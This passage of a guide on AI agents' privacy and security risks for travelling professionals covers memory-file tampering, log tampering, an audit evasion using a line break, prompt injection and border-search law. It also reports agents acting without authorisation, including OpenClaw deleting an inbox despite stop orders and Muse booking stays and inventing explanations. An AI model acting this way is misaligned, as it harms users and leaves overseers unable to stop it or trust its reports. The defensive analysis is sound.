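The operating system has difficulty telling such tampering from normal use. When the agent records that the researcher prefers to meet on Thursdays, it writes a line to its memory file. If an attacker makes the agent record that she wants copies of her drafts sent to a certain address, it writes a similar line to the same file with the same permission.

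An attack might alter four bytes or fewer, for instance by switching a setting from true to false. It might instead make the file unreadable without changing its text. Some agents keep running when they can't load a file, so a rule in it such as "never email transcripts" could stop applying even though nobody had deleted it.

The study tested 23 kinds of file tampering on Linux and compared them with the ordinary activity of agents used for coding, office work, system operations and general assistance. Restrictions on the files either left the attacker another way to change them or also blocked legitimate updates of the same kind. Detection programs with broad coverage raised false alarms about much of the agents' normal activity, and more selective ones missed some of the attacks. Protected backups restored every file the researchers had corrupted, but the owner has to know which backup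 predates the attack, and restoring it erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned since.

Removing a malicious skill or updating a flawed agent may therefore not be enough, because the altered memory or settings can remain.

### Mistakes with no attacker

Matt Robb, the YouTuber whose Muse gave out his home address, had not been hacked. Muse had drafted a template reply to buyers that included the address for collection. Robb thought he was approving only the text and expected Muse to ask him before sending it. But he had chosen "allow always", which approved every later use of the template, so Muse sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer", Engadget reports. A journalist could make the same mistake with a template that includes the place where she meets her sources.

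The internal posts by Meta employees that Reuters reviewed describe actions with no such explanation. One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. Others received messages about childcare requests they had never made and products they had not ordered. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that the agent interrupted another employee's conversation about fishing conditions with what it presented as balances at Capital One and Charles Schwab. The employee said he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it.

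Meta attributes many such messages to hallucination, which is plausible because language models readily produce convincing names and numbers. Reuters could not determine whether the balances were hallucinated or came from another user's account. Hallucinated balances would not have exposed any customer's secrets, but balances from another account would mean that the separation between customers had failed, which would be far more serious for anyone who keeps confidential material in Muse.

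An instruction to be careful may not prevent such mistakes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting the messages in her inbox. It didn't stop when she ordered it to from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. The researcher can't do that from another country if she leaves an agent running on a computer at home.

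Yue's instruction was only text in the context window, and an agent can lose such text when it shortens a long conversation. A control that pauses the agent until the user approves is more dependable if ordinary software enforces it, although the user can switch it off without realising, as Robb's case shows.

Agents can also reach information that the user didn't have in mind when she connected an account. Business Insider reported in September 2026 that Instinct had read a login code from email. Many services email such codes as a second login step, assuming that only the account's owner reads her mail. Once an agent can read the mailbox, this step no longer keeps out the agent or anyone who has hijacked it.

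Other disclosures happen during a task that the agent otherwise completes correctly. The researcher asks it to tell her hotel that she'll arrive late, and it adds that she is meeting a man from the port authority. The hotel needs only her arrival time, but the calendar entry for the meeting is in the agent's context window, and nothing marks it as unsuitable to share with the hotel.

*PrivacyLens*, a 2024 study by Yijia Shao and colleagues, measured this kind of disclosure by giving models everyday tasks along with private information that they should not pass on. GPT-4 disclosed sensitive information in 25.68 per cent of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents sold in 2026. The models did better when asked whether a disclosure was appropriate than when they had to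 act, so questioning an agent about privacy is not a good way to test its discretion.

### Asking the agent what it did

After any of these incidents, a professional needs to know what left the device and who received it. The agent's own account is weak evidence because it can make up an explanation, as Muse apparently did for Jason Aten, and the relevant step may no longer be in its context window.

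O'Reilly pointed out that an attacker who controls an OpenClaw installation can also filter out messages and change the agent's responses before the user sees them. The attacker could then copy the user's mailbox while the agent reports nothing unusual.

The agent's log is better evidence than its answer, but only if nobody has altered it. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but their attack failed on Nanobot's. They also evaded OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which looks for "eval", a command that runs text as code. The audit recognises the command only when the parentheses that follow it are on the same line, so a line break before them hides it.

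Even an intact operating-system log can be misleading. During an attack through the ChatGPT flaw, the log might correctly show that ChatGPT opened the browser, but not that someone else had told it to.

The researcher is better off checking the agent's report against records the agent can't change, such as a mail provider's delivery log or the message a recipient received. Airbnb could confirm a booking and the time it was made. An outsider would have more trouble establishing where the bank balances came from, because the records of what Muse retrieved and generated would be on Meta's servers.

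## Lost, seized and searched devices during travel

When the researcher travels, someone can physically take her laptop, whereas at her desk she mainly has to worry about attackers who reach it through the internet. A thief may take it from a café table, or a border officer may order her to hand it over along with her phone. What they can get from a device depends mostly on whether it is off, locked or unlocked.

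### Off, locked and unlocked

Phones and most recent laptops encrypt their storage. While a phone is off, the keys to the user's files aren't in its memory, and it needs her passcode to recover them. After she enters the passcode, the phone keeps many of those keys in memory even when it is locked, so it can still receive mail and show who is calling. Police forces buy forensic tools that exploit flaws in locked phones that are still running. Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted by themselves if nobody unlocks them for about three days, which clears the keys from memory. A sleeping laptop usually keeps its keys in memory too.

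The last column of the table is mostly inference from how the products work.

| State of the device | What a finder, thief or official gets without an agent | What an agent can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Encrypted data, nearly useless without the passcode | Almost nothing on the device, though a hosted agent keeps working on its provider's servers |
| On but locked | Notification previews, and more if a forensic tool gets past the lock | Whatever the assistant answers from the lock screen; its index and memory if the tool works |
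| Unlocked, offline | Files, downloaded mail and messages, one app at a time | Notes on deleted material; answers drawn from several apps, if the model runs on the device |
| Unlocked, online | Also any account she is still signed in to | Searches and actions across every connected account |

If an unlocked phone has no agent, a thief has to open the apps one at a time and guess that the "H." in the calendar is the man in the Signal thread. With an agent, the thief can type "Who is H., and where do they meet?" This saves time, which matters if the researcher is about to lock the phone remotely. An officer who can't read Chinese could also use English to ask the agent about the researcher's Chinese notes.

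Deleting files before the trip helps less than she might expect, because the agent's memory may still contain the note about the port authority.

When the phone is online, the agent can also use live sessions, which are logins that stay valid without a new password. Many people stay signed in to their mail on their phones, and in that case the agent gives a thief little except speed. The risk is greater if the owner kept her university mailbox off the phone but connected it to a hosted agent whose app is installed there, because the thief may then reach the mailbox through the agent. Changing the mailbox password may not shut the agent out, since a connector often has its own access token. Approval requests also offer little protection if they appear on the stolen phone.

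The agent may also give wrong answers. If an officer asks it whether the traveller has met members of a banned organisation and it reports a meeting that never happened, she has to disprove a claim generated on her own phone.

Gus Hosein, the director of Privacy International, told Politico that someone who steals a phone doesn't automatically get access to the owner's whole life, and that building agents into devices risks undoing this protection. Adevărul's *Telefonul mobil ar putea dezvălui totul despre tine* relays his comment. His argument is plausible, but there seems to be no public record of a thief or an official querying a victim's agent.

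### What a locked phone will answer

Voice assistants have long worked from the lock screen so that people can set a timer or call home without typing a passcode. They normally require the passcode before revealing anything private, but a single case the software fails to handle can expose data. In July 2024, Apple fixed several flaws in iOS that could have let someone holding a locked iPhone get sensitive data through Siri. A similar flaw in Siri AI or Gemini Intelligence could expose more, since these agents can use more of the data on the phone.

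Notifications can leak information even when the software has no security flaw. Signal can hide its own previews, but if the researcher's agent sends her updates as notifications, "Your source confirmed Thursday at 7" may still appear on the locked screen.

### An agent left running in the hotel room

An agent that works through the apps on the screen needs the laptop to stay awake and logged in, so a user who wants the agent to work all afternoon may turn off sleep mode. She can then go out to an interview and send it tasks from her phone. OpenClaw, for example, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps.

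If a professional leaves an agent working on a laptop in a hotel room, someone who enters will find the laptop running, with its encryption keys in memory and perhaps a transcript on the screen. Locking the screen would help, but it may stop an agent that has to click on windows, so the owner has a reason to leave it unlocked.

Her phone can also control the agent on her laptop. A thief who takes the phone while it is unlocked can ask the agent to send transcripts that were never on the phone. This kind of theft is plausible, but there is no known example. Wardle's attack on Muse went in the other direction, from a Mac to a phone.

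The researcher may also be unable to stop the agent. If airport officers have put her phone in airplane mode, the agent in the hotel keeps following its last instructions. If it deletes files while the officers are holding her phone, they might suspect her of destroying evidence.

### What public Wi-Fi exposes

Warnings about hotel and airport Wi-Fi date from when much web traffic was unencrypted and others on the network could read it. Almost all major websites and apps now encrypt their traffic, including what an agent sends to its provider, so the hotel can't normally read the researcher's mail or the pages she sends to a model.

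It can still see when her laptop connects, how much data the laptop sends, the address of each server and often the name of the site. An agent can make this record more revealing. The agent may contact its provider every few seconds during a task, and a large upload right after an interview suggests a recording.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal the subject of a conversation. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that analyses the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a model's answer. In their tests, it identified conversations about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, with high accuracy for many models. Microsoft, OpenAI and some other providers have since added random padding to disguise the pattern.

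Encryption doesn't help if an attacker can get in through the agent. Other hotel guests might be able to open an OpenClaw administration page like those O'Reilly found on the internet. A Wi-Fi login page is written by a stranger, so it could contain a prompt injection that affects an agent operating the browser. Both attacks are plausible, but there are no well-known real cases of either.

### Border searches in the United States

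Officers at the US border follow U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive in force since 1 January. It covers people who enter or leave the country, including citizens.

In a basic search, an officer may look through the device without any suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents. An advanced search requires a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation of the laws that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) enforces or a national security concern. A search still counts as basic if the officer connects equipment only to get past a password, overcome encryption or translate text.

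Officers may examine only information that is on the device. They may not intentionally use the device to reach information that is "solely stored remotely". Before the search, they either ask the traveller to disconnect the device from all networks or disconnect it themselves.

Officers may also ask for the passcode. If they can't inspect a device, they may detain it, ordinarily for up to five days but longer with approval. A US citizen can still enter the country, according to Mondaq's *International Travel And Work Devices*. A foreign national who refuses isn't automatically barred, but officers may consider the refusal when deciding whether to admit her, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025). CBP has 21 days after a search to decide whether to keep copies. It may keep information related to immigration, customs or other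 enforcement matters even without probable cause.

If a traveller claims that material on her device is legally privileged, the officer asks which files, names or addresses the claim covers and contacts CBP's lawyers before searching the material. A filter team of legal and operational staff, or another measure the lawyers approve, then separates the privileged material from the rest. CBP destroys its copies of the privileged material afterwards, unless it finds an imminent threat or has a legal duty to keep them. The traveller has to know where her privileged material is, which is harder if an AI agent has copied parts of her lawyer's advice into its memory.

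Journalists' work material and medical records get weaker protection. Officers must follow "any applicable federal law and CBP policy" and consult CBP's lawyers if they have questions, but the directive doesn't promise a filter team. In October 2026, a psychiatric nurse practitioner, Muhammad Numaan Imam, refused to give his passcode at Washington Dulles airport because his phone contained patient information. Officers seized two iPhones and two laptops from him and his wife. The Ritz Herald's *Federal Judge Orders Detailed Accounting After CBP Returns Seized Devices to Couple*, which relies largely on the couple's account, reports that CBP sent the devices back within a week. The government's lawyer couldn't say whether officials had accessed the devices.

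CBP searched 52,080 devices in the nine months to June 2026, about a third more than in the same period a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%*. About 9 per cent of the searches were advanced. *Border Cops Can Search Your Phone Whenever They Want* (Brown, 2026) reports 55,318 searches in fiscal year 2025, including 13,590 involving US citizens. With 419 million travellers in 2025, the total is roughly one search per 7,600 people.

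The average is a poor guide to the researcher's risk because officers choose whom to search. According to a court filing, *Memorandum in Support* (2026), officers didn't ask to search a journalist's devices when he came back from Iran in 2025, but they held his devices without a warrant after he reported from there in July 2026. BNN Bloomberg reports that officers turned away a French scientist in March 2025 after searching his phone and laptop. A French minister attributed the refusal to messages about the Trump administration's policies, but US officials denied this.

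### Is an agent's copy of cloud data on the device?

The directive doesn't mention AI agents, so the answer has to be inferred from its wording.

Much depends on the word "solely". An email that exists only on a mail server is off limits, but if the agent has saved a summary of it on the laptop, an officer may presumably read the summary. Mondaq's article supports this reading, since it warns that downloaded, cached or automatically accessible information may still be visible in a search. A researcher who leaves her interviews in the cloud to avoid carrying them across the border may therefore still carry a summary of them in the agent's memory.

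It is less clear whether an officer may ask the agent a question. If the model and its index are on the device, the answer comes from information stored there, which the directive lets officers examine through the device's own software. However, officers should also avoid changing the device's contents, and a question usually adds an entry to the agent's history. If the model runs on a server, it can't answer while the device is in airplane mode. Reconnecting the device to let the agent fetch mail from a server would probably break the rule on remote data.

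An officer who types a question to the phone's agent connects no equipment, so under the directive's definition this would be a basic search and need no suspicion. Yet the agent might sort through years of messages in seconds, an analysis that would normally make the search advanced. A court concerned with how much a search reveals might not treat this one as basic just because no equipment was connected.

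### What American courts require

Courts already disagree about searches that use equipment. On 15 July 2026, Michael Nachmanoff, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled on the search of phones belonging to Osama Abu Irshaid, a US citizen who directs a Palestinian advocacy organisation. An officer at Dulles had cited a national security concern to justify an advanced search. Nachmanoff held that a forensic search requires individualised suspicion and that the officers had none, according to The American Conservative's *The Government Faces High-Stakes Search-and-Seizure Challenges in Virginia*.

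Other hearings in the same federal district suggest a stricter rule. In the *Blumenthal v Mullin Transcript of Motions Hearing July 29 2026* (2026), the judge expressed the belief that the law of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, now requires a warrant for an advanced search. In the Imam case, Judge Leonie Brinkema said that no proper search of the phone was possible "without Court permission, in my view". Both judges were speaking during hearings, so their remarks carry less weight than a ruling.

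In New York, a traveller has less protection. The Second Circuit, the appeals court there, declined to require a warrant in *US v. Alisigwe*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border* notes that the majority called phone searches at the border "routine", which means officers need no suspicion, though one judge disagreed on that point. The *Anibowei Appendix* (2026) is part of a petition for Supreme Court review of a similar case from another appeals court. Until the Supreme Court sets a national standard, the researcher's rights may depend on which airport she flies into.

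### Schedule 7 in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the main power is Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000. It lets officers stop people without suspicion at ports, airports and international rail stations to determine whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. Officers can question someone for up to six hours, copy the data on the person's devices and keep the devices for seven days, or longer in some circumstances.

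Refusing to give a passcode can be a crime under Schedule 7, punishable by up to three months in prison. In 2017, a court convicted Muhammad Rabbani, director of the campaign group Cage, for refusing to hand over his passwords at Heathrow, and gave him a conditional discharge. He said he was protecting a client's account of torture. The case shows that a promise of confidentiality is not necessarily a defence.

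The special rules for journalists come largely from a 2013 stop at Heathrow, where police took files that David Miranda was carrying for his partner, the journalist Glenn Greenwald. In 2016, the Court of Appeal found the stop lawful but held that Schedule 7 lacked adequate safeguards for journalistic material. Under the code of practice, officers should not examine material they have reasonable grounds to believe is legally privileged, and they face restrictions on how they handle journalistic material. Under a parallel 2019 power concerning hostile activity by foreign states, police generally need an independent commissioner's approval before they can use confidential material of either kind.

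The Home Office has recorded a few thousand Schedule 7 examinations annually in recent years. These figures can't be compared directly with the American ones, because the Home Office counts people examined and CBP counts devices searched.

The American limit on remote data may not apply in London. In 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed to let officers extract online data through devices taken from people they stop at ports. A hosted agent's connectors would make this power considerably more useful to officers.

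### The seizure of a Washington Post reporter's devices

The best public record of how a device's state affects how well it withstands a search comes from the FBI's search of Hannah Natanson's home on 14 January 2026. Natanson covers the federal government for The Washington Post, and agents were looking for evidence against a government contractor accused of leaking classified information. They took a phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a voice recorder and a sports watch, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of 24 February. Natanson had almost 1,200 confidential sources, most of whom contacted her through Signal.

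The reporter's personal laptop, the recorder and the drive were powered off, according to an FBI declaration quoted in The Dissenter's *FBI Says Reporter They Raided 'Misled Investigators'*. Her iPhone was on but in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that disables some features to make the phone harder to hack. Her work MacBook was on, in a backpack in the kitchen. Agents put her finger on the laptop's fingerprint reader, as the warrant allowed, and it unlocked immediately.

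The FBI couldn't get into Washington Post reporter Natanson's iPhone. Based on a court record, 404 Media's *FBI Couldn't Get into WaPo Reporter's iPhone Because It Had Lockdown Mode* attributes this to Lockdown Mode, but notes that the phone may not stay inaccessible. A later tool might open it, and one phone can't establish how well Lockdown Mode works in general. Natanson also used Signal on a computer, so keeping the FBI out of her phone wasn't enough to protect her sources.

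The magistrate judge, William Porter, had approved a warrant only for records relating to the contractor. He later criticised the government for applying for it without mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for journalists' material. In February, he refused to order the immediate return of all the devices, but barred the government from searching them with its own filter team. The court would review the contents itself, and the government would have to return everything outside the warrant. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*, the government had suggested that Natanson buy a new phone and laptop and start again, which Porter called "unjust and unreasonable".

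District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the decision on 4 May in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He noted that there might be only a handful of relevant documents, compared with more than a thousand irrelevant ones. In November, the Fourth Circuit expressed a similar concern for unrelated sources when it ordered a judge to narrow a demand for journalists' LinkedIn records, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*.

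The court started its review on 18 May and by 26 May, more than four months after the search, had cleared only the voice recorder and its memory card for return (Porter, 2026).

No agent appears to have been involved in the case, but one could make a review like this harder. Porter has to separate records about one contractor from records about other sources, which is feasible when they are in different messages and files. An agent's memory might combine them in a single note, such as a list of everyone who had confirmed a story. The court would then have to redact the note before the government could see it, and a judge who didn't know the sources might miss a detail that identified one of them.

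## Permissions and exclusions in operating systems and apps

An agent can combine several sources in one note only if it could read about all of them. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Signal have introduced ways to keep agents out of particular apps or folders, most since autumn 2025. Each control covers only some agents and some ways of reading, so a professional usually needs more than one.

### macOS

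In macOS 27.2, an installed agent could get access to nearly everything on a Mac through two settings, "Full Disk Access" and "Device Control and Data Access". The second let an app read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to Apple's description in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). A user who turned it on so that an agent could answer her email also allowed the agent to monitor what she typed.

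Apple said in October 2026 that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed users' files, mail and messages without the users fully understanding this, and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* traces the statement to the dispute over Jason Aten's messages. Apple released the new disk controls on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3.

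The update splits Device Control and Data Access into two settings. Accessibility is now meant for assistive technology, while System & App Protection Override is for programs that automate other apps, as agents do. Users choose which apps such a program may control, for example Mail but not Messages. They can also require it to ask every time, and an indicator shows when one app is controlling another, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*.

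Apple still offers Full Disk Access but has made it tedious to grant. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps. The default button is now Choose Folders. To open the whole disk, a user has to click Bypass System Protections instead, then a red OK button for each type of data, then a button that turns the access on. She then enters her password and confirms once more.

Folder limits would help the researcher considerably. If her agent can open only the folder with her travel receipts, an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection can steal the receipts but not her transcripts. Limits by app are coarser. An agent allowed to control Mail can open her lawyer's advice as easily as a hotel booking, because the macOS permission covers the whole mailbox.

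The changes apply only to new requests. An agent that received Full Disk Access in September keeps it after the update, and International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* notes that users have to review such permissions themselves. Unless they do, the update won't protect many of the people most at risk, who installed an agent early and agreed to every request.

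Tsai also criticises the lack of a programming interface for the new choices. An agent can't request access to a particular folder or check which folders it can access. Its developer has to write instructions for users to select the folders in the system settings. When the agent fails, some users will probably grant full access because they can't tell which folder it needs.

Apple was still adjusting the details in late 2026. Code in an earlier beta suggested that apps would no longer appear automatically in the Full Disk Access list, according to *macOS could make Full Disk Access harder for apps to get* (Chawake, 2026). In the third beta, the "+" button lists apps that have recently requested access. Apple also removed options that let testers turn off some of the new protections, as TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports. macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 1 December, with a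 public release due later that month, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026).

The new permissions restrict other companies' agents. The same update lets Siri AI manage files and folders directly and carry out more complex actions in Messages and Calendar, TecnoAndroid reports. It also adds support for traditional Chinese, so people who write in it are no longer accidentally protected by Siri AI's inability to handle the language. To limit Siri AI on a Mac, users have to use a separate list of excluded apps, which is also available on the iPhone.

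An earlier, less noticed change in macOS 27 blocks programs from opening files in another developer's protected app folders. macOS doesn't ask the user for permission, but the user can allow access in the settings. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) quotes Apple's release notes, which add that macOS may also protect data that malware commonly targets. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer who discovered the change when Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder. Outside the sandbox, the protection covers a hand-picked set of apps, so users can't assume that it includes their notes app.

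### Windows

In Microsoft's agent workspace, an agent works on a separate desktop, which limits how much it can see of the user's desktop. Since the December 2025 builds, each agent has had a settings page where the user chooses whether it may open her files always, only after asking (the default) or never. Microsoft's description, last updated that month, covers a preview version.

The user's choice to allow or refuse access covers all six folders the agent may request, so a researcher who wants help sorting her pictures has to share Documents as well. She can keep her interviews outside those six folders, preferably in another folder inside her user profile. A new folder at the top level of the C: drive is less safe because all signed-in users can normally open it, and Microsoft says that agent accounts can open any folder of this kind.

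An agent in the workspace can also use any app installed for all users of the computer, but it can't use an app installed for just one user. Connectors need permission too, and the user can turn them on separately for each agent.

Under Microsoft's published principles, agents must be able to produce logs, users should be able to review the steps of a plan and approve it, and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". Such a log would help a professional find out what data left her laptop, but the principle doesn't show that the preview already keeps one.

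The workspace restricts only agents that run inside it, such as Microsoft's Copilot Actions. OpenClaw, or any other program that runs under the user's own account, can still read whatever the user can.

In the preview, Windows also would not go to sleep during an active Copilot conversation, a fault that matters to anyone who leaves a laptop in a hotel room.

### iPhone

iOS keeps apps apart strictly enough that an installed agent can read little outside its own storage, as Muse's failure to read Signal on an iPhone showed. The built-in agent is a different matter, because Siri AI searches Apple's own apps by default.

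When Siri AI launched, users who wanted to keep it out of an app had to change several settings. They could turn off Show Content in Search, as Engadget's *Siri can index more of your personal data* explains, but Siri could still read the app when it was on the screen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, campaigned for a single, simple setting, which Apple added in October 2026 with iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change on EFF's behalf in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*.

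Once the researcher adds Signal to the Excluded Apps list, Siri can't search the app, act in it or interpret its screen. Signal's content also disappears from the phone's search and suggestions, so she can no longer find an old message by typing a name into the phone's search field. Engadget's *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri* suggests testing the setting by asking Siri what the last message said, excluding Messages, and asking again.

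iOS excludes no apps by default. Somebody who never opens this menu has the same exposure as before, or rather more, because iOS 27.2 also gave Siri AI new material to read. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) lists voicemails, photos attached to messages, Safari history and the people invited to calendar events among the additions. Siri AI can now recall past conversations as well. A journalist who excludes Signal but forgets Calendar may still let Siri see whom she is meeting.

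The list works only against Siri. It has no effect on a hosted agent with a connector to the same mailbox.

### Android

Android has one set of controls for installed agents and another for Gemini.

The user can withdraw an installed agent's notification access in the system settings. Android 12 and later also let her choose which apps' notifications the agent can see, so on many phones she could allow those from her calendar but not from Signal. Phone makers put this setting in different places, and an agent's developer has little reason to mention it during setup. Activist Checklist, a guide for campaigners, recommends setting Signal's own notifications to "No Name or Content".

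The settings that control what Gemini can access are scattered. Its list of connected apps is opt-in, and Signal isn't on it because Signal doesn't support the feature. Gemini can still read Signal's notifications if a setting called Device Assistance is on. Basic functions such as timers need this setting, so EFF thinks most people have it on. A third setting, Use screen and app data, controls whether Gemini can read the screen.

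The last two settings apply to the whole phone. A doctor can't let Gemini read a train timetable on her screen while blocking it from reading her messages with patients. EFF wants Google to let users switch both off for individual apps, as Apple's list does. It has also complained that the documentation is poor. After a long search, it still couldn't establish as clearly as it wanted how the companies handle messages when their AI reads or summarises notifications.

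Google's promises about how Gemini operates other apps, such as leaving the final confirmation to the user, limit what Gemini does more than what it reads. Gemini has to see an app's screen to operate it, so it has already read the screen by the time it asks the user before pressing "Send".

### Signal's blocks

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it would stop built-in agents from capturing its screen. On iOS 27, the app blocks screenshots by default through a new setting, Block Siri AI. Klosowski (2026) notes in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that users only have to update the app. A Help Net Security reporter tested the protection by taking a screenshot and got Signal's logo on a white background.

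Signal's protection is weaker on Android. The app turns on its existing Screen security setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Signal decided against blocking all screenshots because that would have made the app worse to use. The protection therefore depends on detecting the assistant, and Signal offers it only on Android versions where it can detect one.

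Signal has no such block on the Mac. Apple has retired the older tools for hiding a window, and according to Signal, the replacements work only for streaming video and other copy-protected material. Signal tells Mac users to add the app to Siri's excluded list, but that list doesn't apply to Muse or ChatGPT.

Even when the blocks work, they interfere with some legitimate uses. A journalist who receives a threat on Signal can't take a screenshot for her editor until she turns the protection off, although TechRadar says she can pause it for ten minutes on an iPhone. A blind user who wants Siri to describe a picture from a friend has to do the same. Ordinary screen readers should in principle still work, because they don't need a picture of the screen. But Signal's earlier warning about its Windows block leaves some doubt, and there seems to be no published test of the new blocks with disabled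 users.

The blocks don't stop an agent that uses the accessibility interface, notifications or stored files.

The table compares the controls with the five ways an agent can read another app. Some entries are inferences from how a control works.

| Control | Screen capture | Accessibility interface | Notifications | Files | Connectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| macOS 27.3 (beta), for installed agents | Uncertain; screen recording also has its own permission | Limits by app | No specific limit | Limits by folder | No |
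| Windows agent workspace | Mostly blocks; the agent has its own desktop | Mostly blocks, for the same reason | Not documented | One choice for six folders | Limits by agent |
| Separation of apps on iOS, for installed agents | Mostly blocks; users can still share the screen | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | No |
| Siri's Excluded Apps | Blocks Siri | Not documented | Not documented | Blocks Siri's search | Blocks Siri's actions |
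| Android notification access | No | No | Blocks, by app on many phones | No | No |
| Gemini's settings | Block for all apps at once | Not documented | Block for all apps at once | Not documented | Limit by app |
| Signal's screen block | Blocks on iPhone and Windows; on Android after detection; not on Mac | No | No | No | No |

On a Mac, the new controls help most in limiting an installed agent's use of the accessibility interface and its access to files. Nearly every control is weakest against connectors, because the data come from the service's servers and the operating system may not be involved at all. To stop this access, the user has to disconnect the account in the agent or at the service.

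### Should developers be able to shut agents out?

Signal can't disable screenshots for agents without also disabling them for people. The documented opt-out that Whittaker wants would leave an app's ordinary functions intact, so the journalist could take her screenshot while Siri had no access to the app's content. It would also protect people who never look at their settings, and it would close access routes that Signal can't close on its own.

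EFF says that AI built into a device should never access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. This would give Signal much of what it wants, because it would block agents by default. EFF's rule would also let a user grant an agent access if she wanted to. Signal's request leaves unclear whether she could overrule the developer, though users can turn off all of Signal's own blocks.

A user should be able to override an app's refusal to give an agent access, at least for her own use. A researcher with an injured hand, for example, may need an agent to open her messages and type the replies. If every app could refuse permanently, she would depend on dozens of companies to let her use her own phone.

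The people who write to a user also have an interest in whether an agent reads their messages, and her consent doesn't cover them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* calls this a problem of human trust more than of technology, since a recipient could always take screenshots and store them with a cloud provider. That is true of a recipient who means to share a message, but less so of one who doesn't know that her agent is reading it, like the Meta employee whose sister wrote to her on Signal. A default that keeps agents out would prevent most of these accidental disclosures, and recipients who switched it off would at least know they had let an agent in.

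A block that interferes with a screen reader may leave a blind person unable to find the switch that turns it off, so disabled users need more than that switch. In macOS 27.3, Apple lets developers of assistive technology apply for an entitlement, a special authorisation that preserves the old behaviour for new installations. Apple has said that known apps keep this behaviour for now without the entitlement. This spares blind users a row of red buttons, but it lets Apple decide what counts as assistive technology. Some people use a general-purpose agent because it describes images or operates badly designed apps better than a screen reader does, and Apple might classify that agent as an automation tool instead.

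The most workable version of Signal's request would therefore let a developer set the default, let the user override it for a named agent, and exempt assistive tools from the start. It still wouldn't give the sender any control. None of the three companies had announced such an opt-out by the end of November, though Whittaker wrote that she was cautiously optimistic about talks with Apple and Google.

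### Do people read permission prompts?

All these controls depend on users noticing and understanding requests. Research on older systems suggests that many don't. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17 per cent of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. In their online survey, 3 per cent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed a full list of permissions before installation, which is easier to ignore than a single question during use, so the figures may overstate the problem on a modern phone.

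People also object to access they have technically allowed. Primal Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones for a week, then asked the owners about particular cases. At least 80 per cent would have blocked one or more requests, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests, often because the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. It is harder to judge whether an agent needs particular data, because it could plausibly need almost anything.

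People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings and found that activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply when they saw the same warning a second time. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

Design can make a large difference, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. Apple's red buttons may therefore make people stop, at least the first few times, but nobody seems to have tested them yet.

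There is little evidence on agents themselves. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users approved by habit, but repeatedly approving harmless requests is how such a habit would form. If an agent asked for approval 40 times a day, for example, and one request in a thousand would send a confidential file to the wrong person, the user would meet a dangerous request about every 25 days. It would look much like the roughly one thousand harmless requests before it.

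Early testers of macOS 27.3 are already tired of its indicator, and Help Net Security quotes one who called it "super annoying, especially for apps I've already granted permission". The complaint is reasonable, since a window manager controls other apps all day. But if the indicator is nearly always on, it won't help the researcher much in noticing when an agent opens her messages.

Apple has also tried the opposite approach. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* points out that the rule on other developers' app folders removed a prompt and made refusal the default. Without a prompt, a user can't approve access by habit, but she may not know why a program has stopped working and may grant it Full Disk Access to fix the problem. Folder limits avoid most of this difficulty because the researcher has to think carefully only once, when she chooses the folders, and macOS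 then enforces her choice even when she is tired or in a hurry.

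## Isolation and rules enforced outside the model

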